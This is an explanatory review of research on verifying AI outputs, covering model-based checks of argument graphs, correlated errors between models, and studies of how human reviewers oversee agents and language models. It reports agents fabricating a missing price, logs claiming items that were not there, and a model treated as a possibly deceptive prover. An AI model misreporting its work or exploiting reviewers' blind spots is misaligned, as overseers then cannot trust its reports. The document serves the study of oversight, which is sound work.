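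In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" as unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash did too, but it also wrongly flagged "'Underinfusion' is mitigated", which did have support. The case used the label G3 for both goals, which apparently caused the error.

The models also scored each case for quality. Their average scores were similar, but they agreed on individual scores about as often as chance would predict. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Low agreement does not show which model was wrong, and Yu and colleagues had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with.

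#### A test with known faults

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted the faults themselves, so the faults were known. They started with 112 short texts whose arguments people had already turned into graphs, and made 404 copies of the graphs, each with one fault. They then showed every graph to a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, three times.

The model detected every duplicate identifier and every link to a missing item, 97 per cent of circular arguments and 96 per cent of missing fields, but it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as faulty. For about 6 per cent of the correct graphs, it gave different verdicts on identical input. Some false alarms occurred because it treated an exception, which blocks an argument, as a premise supporting it. Ordinary code found all the faults with no false alarms, and took about a thousandth of a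 second per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the model.

These were structural faults in small graphs of three to ten nodes. The experiment does not measure how well the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, but it does give a good reason to run the fixed-rule checks first. Bąba and Chudziak propose using a model only for questions that no exact check can answer, and a person for those that remain in doubt.

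#### NASA's objections

NASA researchers had already questioned how others were testing such tools. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, slides, May 2025) surveys 14 works on using language models to write arguments, propose defeaters or translate arguments into formal language. Only eight describe a study of how well the idea worked.

Four works tested a model's knowledge, for example by asking how many elements a goal structure has. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and that knowing a notation is different from being able to judge an argument.

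Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, researchers asked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported that the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters on their list. Graydon and Lehman raise several objections to such tests:

- The researchers took their examples from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read.
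- The examples were small academic ones that left out much of what real certification requires.
- Nobody knows the right number of defeaters. A model that found a serious doubt missing from the list would get no credit for it.
- The studies did not compare the models with cheaper help for human reviewers, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the tools would save much money, because thinking through an argument costs more than typing it. Supervising a model's output is a different job from writing the argument, and an engineer doing it may be tempted to take short cuts. They conclude that the studies had not shown that the tools work, and call for experiments on how people perform when using them.

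Models have improved greatly since then, but that does not fix the flaws in the test's design. Most of the objections also apply to the study by Yu and colleagues, which used published cases with no more than 76 elements each. Real cases can be far larger, and Yu and colleagues mention one for air traffic control that is more than 500 pages long. A more convincing experiment would give an unpublished case with known faults to a model, to experienced reviewers, and to reviewers with a checklist, then count the faults each group found. Work on measuring the quality of model-written defeaters is still at an early stage. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) presents its case study as a foundation for later experiments.

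### When the checker repeats the mistake

GANDR uses the same model as drafter and critic. Hiding the drafter's reasoning prevents the critic from copying it, but if the model misunderstands a legal term, it may do so in both roles. The second check then adds little, as when two safety analysts misread a requirement in the same way. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave a critic from a different model family to future work.

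Checking with a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying design. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites results from one leaderboard where two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

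Models that grade answers have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of automatic grader. It reports 252 language-model verdicts on 84 cases in which a grader of the cheaper kind was confident but wrong. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 242 verdicts, or 96 per cent, where about 50 per cent would be expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters had often disagreed about these cases. But the language models also repeated the grader's answer in some cases where the raters were unanimous.

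Shared errors also limit the benefit of combining models. *MArgE* (2025) extends the method of Freedman and colleagues by combining arguments from several models, which may bring in points that one model would have missed. But if two models produce the same mistaken argument, DF-QuAD counts it twice.

A checker that shares none of the writer's misconceptions can still fail if it uses the same flawed evidence. GANDR's critic receives only the eight passages that the drafter received. If the search had found the 30-day appeal rule but not the 60-day one, both would have lacked the passage that settles the question, even if the critic came from another developer. A separate search for sources that contradict the claim would be more likely to find the 60-day rule.

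## What human reviewers do with the records

Automatic checks leave some decisions to people, such as whether to approve a claim, how to correct a draft or whether an agent has finished its task. A record helps these reviewers only if it changes what they notice or do. Several research teams have tested whether records have this effect, mostly with small groups, and the results are less encouraging than the idea behind the records might suggest.

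### Less trust in the model, but no more editing

*PaperTrail* reports a study in which 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each used two interfaces. One was PaperTrail, which matches the claims in a model's answer to claims and evidence in research papers. The other had ordinary citations, and clicking on a sentence brought up the source passage. The developers excluded another 12 participants who had rushed through without using the system, typed gibberish or given up because it was too slow.

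Participants edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini model had written. The first compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against likely criticism from peer reviewers. Participants could question the model about the papers, and the instructions suggested about 20 minutes for each draft. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the developers varied which interface came first.

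| Measure | Scale | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 1 to 7, from a questionnaire | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the model's draft | 0 (all rewritten) to 1 (no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and the final text | 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | Questionnaire average | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce differences so large. The differences in reliance and confidence were not. To measure reliance, the developers removed common words such as "the" and compared the draft with the participant's final version:

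reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version).

If a draft has 150 such words and a participant replaces 40 of them, reliance is 1 − 40/150, or about 0.73.

The developers offer several explanations for why people trusted the model less but edited no more. More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time, and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. One participant admitted relying on the AI more because time was short. Learning a crowded new interface may also have distracted people from the writing. Some may have left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any serious problem. The developers add that people tend to fall back on quick judgements when checking is hard, and that nobody told the participants whether their edits had made the text more accurate.

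The reliance measure may be part of the explanation. Someone who corrected the one wrong figure in a draft would score 0.99, the same as someone who changed one word for style. The developers did not assess the quality of the edits, so it is unclear whether PaperTrail's users removed more errors. It is also unclear whether people who saw ordinary citations trusted the model too much.

PaperTrail shows claims and evidence but not the argument that connects them, because it does not extract warrants, qualifiers or rebuttals. The study is therefore only indirect evidence of how people would use a full CAE record.

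### Checking the work of a computer-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

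In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the task wrong in:

- one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart;
- five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site;
- ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

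The agent's most common fault in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it could not find it. This happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary. They wrote the summaries by hand for the second study, in which participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

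| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers that participants judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | The requirements the answer must meet, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may explain the result. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price in the fourth step, and a summary of the plan will not show the mistake. However, the comparison between the designs is weak, because each had its own set of tasks and the flowchart and the specification differed by six judgements out of 23.

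The third study tested a more polished version of the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant lines and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published averages.

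| Result | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent only because participants stopped rejecting two correct answers. They also became more confident in their wrong judgements, which could be dangerous if confident people are less likely to ask for a second opinion.

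The marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Haddon-Cave similarly worried about safety cases that lull readers into a false sense of security. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

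### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People who have already seen an AI's answer may look mainly for evidence that it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew these subjects. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and told participants only that it was usually but not always correct.

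In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The conversations raised their accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent if they had always accepted the model's original answer.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but when the model's original answer was wrong, these participants were right more often than the others. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it is some evidence for including the case against a claim in a record.

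The second study gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it. The list may have failed because it was poor. Subject experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions were likely to help.

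After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Suppose an AI advises that a contract is void, and gives four accurate statements of law and one that does not apply to the case. A person who looks up the four accurate statements may feel that the advice is sound, although it depends on the fifth. A CAE record with many supported claims could have the same effect.

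Ten other people answered the questions with web research but no AI, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would answer more of these questions correctly. But better models may make people even more willing to accept the errors that remain.

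### Four experts and the whole argument

GroundWork, a system by Vink and colleagues, includes the part that PaperTrail leaves out. It displays all six of Toulmin's parts of an argument as a diagram that a person and a language model can both work on. The model's proposed changes take effect only when the person accepts them.

In one of the researchers' demonstrations, the claim is that adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing treatment helps patients. GroundWork finds 16 items of evidence for the claim and four against. Colouring the items by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. One of the opposing items comes from a clinical trial in which tumours responded in 27.7 per cent of patients given the combination and 36.0 per cent of those given the existing treatment alone. The mouse studies support the claim only if their results carry over to people. None of the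 documents states that warrant, so GroundWork labels it as inferred, and the user can question it directly.

Vink and colleagues then showed the system to four experts, in consultancy, product development, law and immunology. Each session lasted about an hour and combined an interview with a guided demonstration. The experts recognised the parts of an argument from their own work but put them together differently. The lawyer usually starts with a claim and looks for support, while the consultant gathers pieces until they form an overall picture.

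They also wanted to know how much each item of evidence should count. The lawyer gives a Supreme Court ruling more weight than any number of lower-court rulings, and the immunologist does not treat a paper as established evidence until other scientists have reviewed it. A link marked "supports" doesn't show how much weight the evidence deserves, so a tally of 16 items to four can mislead even if every link is correct.

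The consultant raised a different concern, saying that putting documents in order is "my way of learning to understand those documents". Barrell made much the same argument for having offshore operators write their own safety cases. If software builds the whole record, the reviewer may understand the material less well when judging it.

The experts did not complete a task with GroundWork, and the researchers did not compare it with another interface. The experts' comments are useful for design, but they do not show that seeing the warrant helps people catch errors. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same flawed answers, showing one group only the claims and evidence and the other the full argument, and counting the faults each group finds.

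### Three costs and a budget

Qian and Ge divide the cost of verifying an AI's output into three parts:

- **Representation cost** is the work of making the output checkable, such as extracting its claims, storing the record and keeping it up to date.
- **Checking cost** covers the reviewer's time, the computing needed to repeat an experiment, and any fees for a model that acts as judge.
- **Trust cost** is the work of finding out how reliable the checks are and what they miss, for example by trying them on outputs with known faults.

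A design can reduce one of these costs by increasing another. In the third agent study, the new interface saved people about 40 seconds for each error they caught, but the researchers had prepared its summaries and links by hand. That work is a representation cost, and the timings don't include it. A green tick based on the agent's own account also saves checking time, but the reviewer still has to find out whether to trust the tick.

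Qian and Ge propose measuring whether an audit succeeds within a budget. An audit succeeds if it stays within its limit for each of the three costs and either finds the flaw that undermines the output or correctly accepts an output that has no such flaw. In their MATH scores example, the checking budget is enough to open five items of evidence or rerun the experiment once. If the reviewer uses the budget on the rerun, they miss the mismatched tests and the audit fails. The audit succeeds if they compare the settings first.

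They report false alarms separately because a reviewer could otherwise score well by objecting to everything. If 80 of 100 reports contained a serious flaw, such a reviewer could succeed in 80 audits while wrongly rejecting all 20 sound reports. The measure also requires someone to know which reports are flawed, so it suits tests with planted faults better than everyday work.

### Human review as an interactive proof

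A reviewer can make several checks, because one check can miss a fault. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how much this helps in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They use an idea from theoretical computer science called an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier tests it with questions whose answers the verifier can check. The prover is a language model, which may try to deceive, and the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes.

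The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, and accepts it after it has passed enough of them. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the reviewer does the check correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the reviewer does so. A check exposes a false claim with a probability of at least c(1 − q), so the probability that a false claim passes is at most

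r = 1 − c(1 − q).

A false claim passes n such checks with probability at most rⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. But a true claim can also fail if the reviewer makes a mistake or the model gives an inadequate answer. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, and this lower bound also shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that q is 0.20 and the model always answers adequately, so a is 1. The reviewer wants at most a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false claim and at least an 80 per cent chance of accepting a true one. The table compares a careful reviewer, who does 98 per cent of checks correctly, with one who does 80 per cent. For the careful reviewer, r = 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.216.

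| Number of checks | Careful reviewer: accepts a false claim (at most) | Careful reviewer: accepts a true claim (at least) | Less careful reviewer: accepts a false claim (at most) | Less careful reviewer: accepts a true claim (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 98.0% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 96.0% | 13.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 94.1% | 4.7% | 51.2% |
| 11 | under 0.01% | 80.1% | under 0.01% | 8.6% |
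| 12 | under 0.01% | 78.5% | under 0.01% | 6.9% |

The careful reviewer meets both targets with any number of checks from 2 to 11. Zhang and colleagues get the same range in a similar example, where c starts at 0.985 and falls slightly with each check. For the less careful reviewer, there is no number of checks at which the bounds guarantee both targets. Three checks are enough to guard against false claims, but the reviewer may then reject nearly half of the true ones.

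The result also depends on checks that are good at exposing false claims. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks only one, a check of one requirement chosen at random will find the conflict one time in 100, so q is 0.99. Even a perfect reviewer would need 230 random checks to get the chance of missing the conflict below 10 per cent. Checking each requirement once would settle the question in 100 checks. Random checks are therefore a poor way to look for a single hidden fault in a long record, such as the mismatched MATH scores.

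Some tasks allow much stronger checks. To test whether AB = C for matrices A, B and C, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, and each test takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A and B again. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication, allowing the same total effort for each. With the five tests, the reviewer accepts a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for the full multiplication, where one slip can spoil the result. Only the five tests meet the paper's limit of 5 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues had to assume how mentally demanding each method is, and when they halve the assumed demand of the full multiplication, it meets the limit too.

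Nobody has measured c for people checking AI outputs in this way. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, but used a second language model as the reviewer. Their bounds allow the checks to depend on one another, but c must hold at every step, whatever has happened before. A reviewer who misunderstands a rule may get every check of that rule wrong, so c could be close to zero. Confirmation bias could also reduce c if a reviewer who has seen five checks pass looks less carefully at the sixth.

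### Designs that the results favour

The agent studies suggest that a list of what an answer must satisfy and what the agent assumed, shown with the full log, is better than a summary of the agent's steps. Wherever possible, a fixed-rule check or a record outside the agent's control should determine how each requirement is marked. Where neither is available, it would be more honest to write "the agent reports that it did this" than to show a green tick.

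Reviewers should probably also form a view before they see the AI's. Recchia and colleagues' results weakly support this, and DeepMind's outside reviewers similarly wrote down their own doubts before discussing them. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for checking the claims in research papers, used this order in a test with ten graduate students and 36 papers. The students first listed and judged the claims themselves. On average they found 68 per cent of the claims in a combined list, while the system found 88 per cent. They later examined findings missing from their own reports and accepted 85 per cent of the system's judgements. A record can therefore alert reviewers to points they missed, although some of the students' agreement with the system may be confirmation bias.

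Reviewers with little time can start where automatic checkers disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 100 claims about heart treatment that an automatic checker had accepted, and found five errors. One was a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Of the claims a second model had disputed, 27.3 per cent were wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent of claims chosen at random. The 27.3 per cent is very uncertain because, with only five errors in the sample, it must be three claims out of 11.

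The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, of which an estimated 452 were wrong. If the sample consisted only of these two groups, the published rates imply that the second model disputed about 540 of the accepted claims, and that about 150 of those were wrong. Experts who checked only the disputed claims, about 4 per cent of those accepted, would find a third of the errors and miss about 300.
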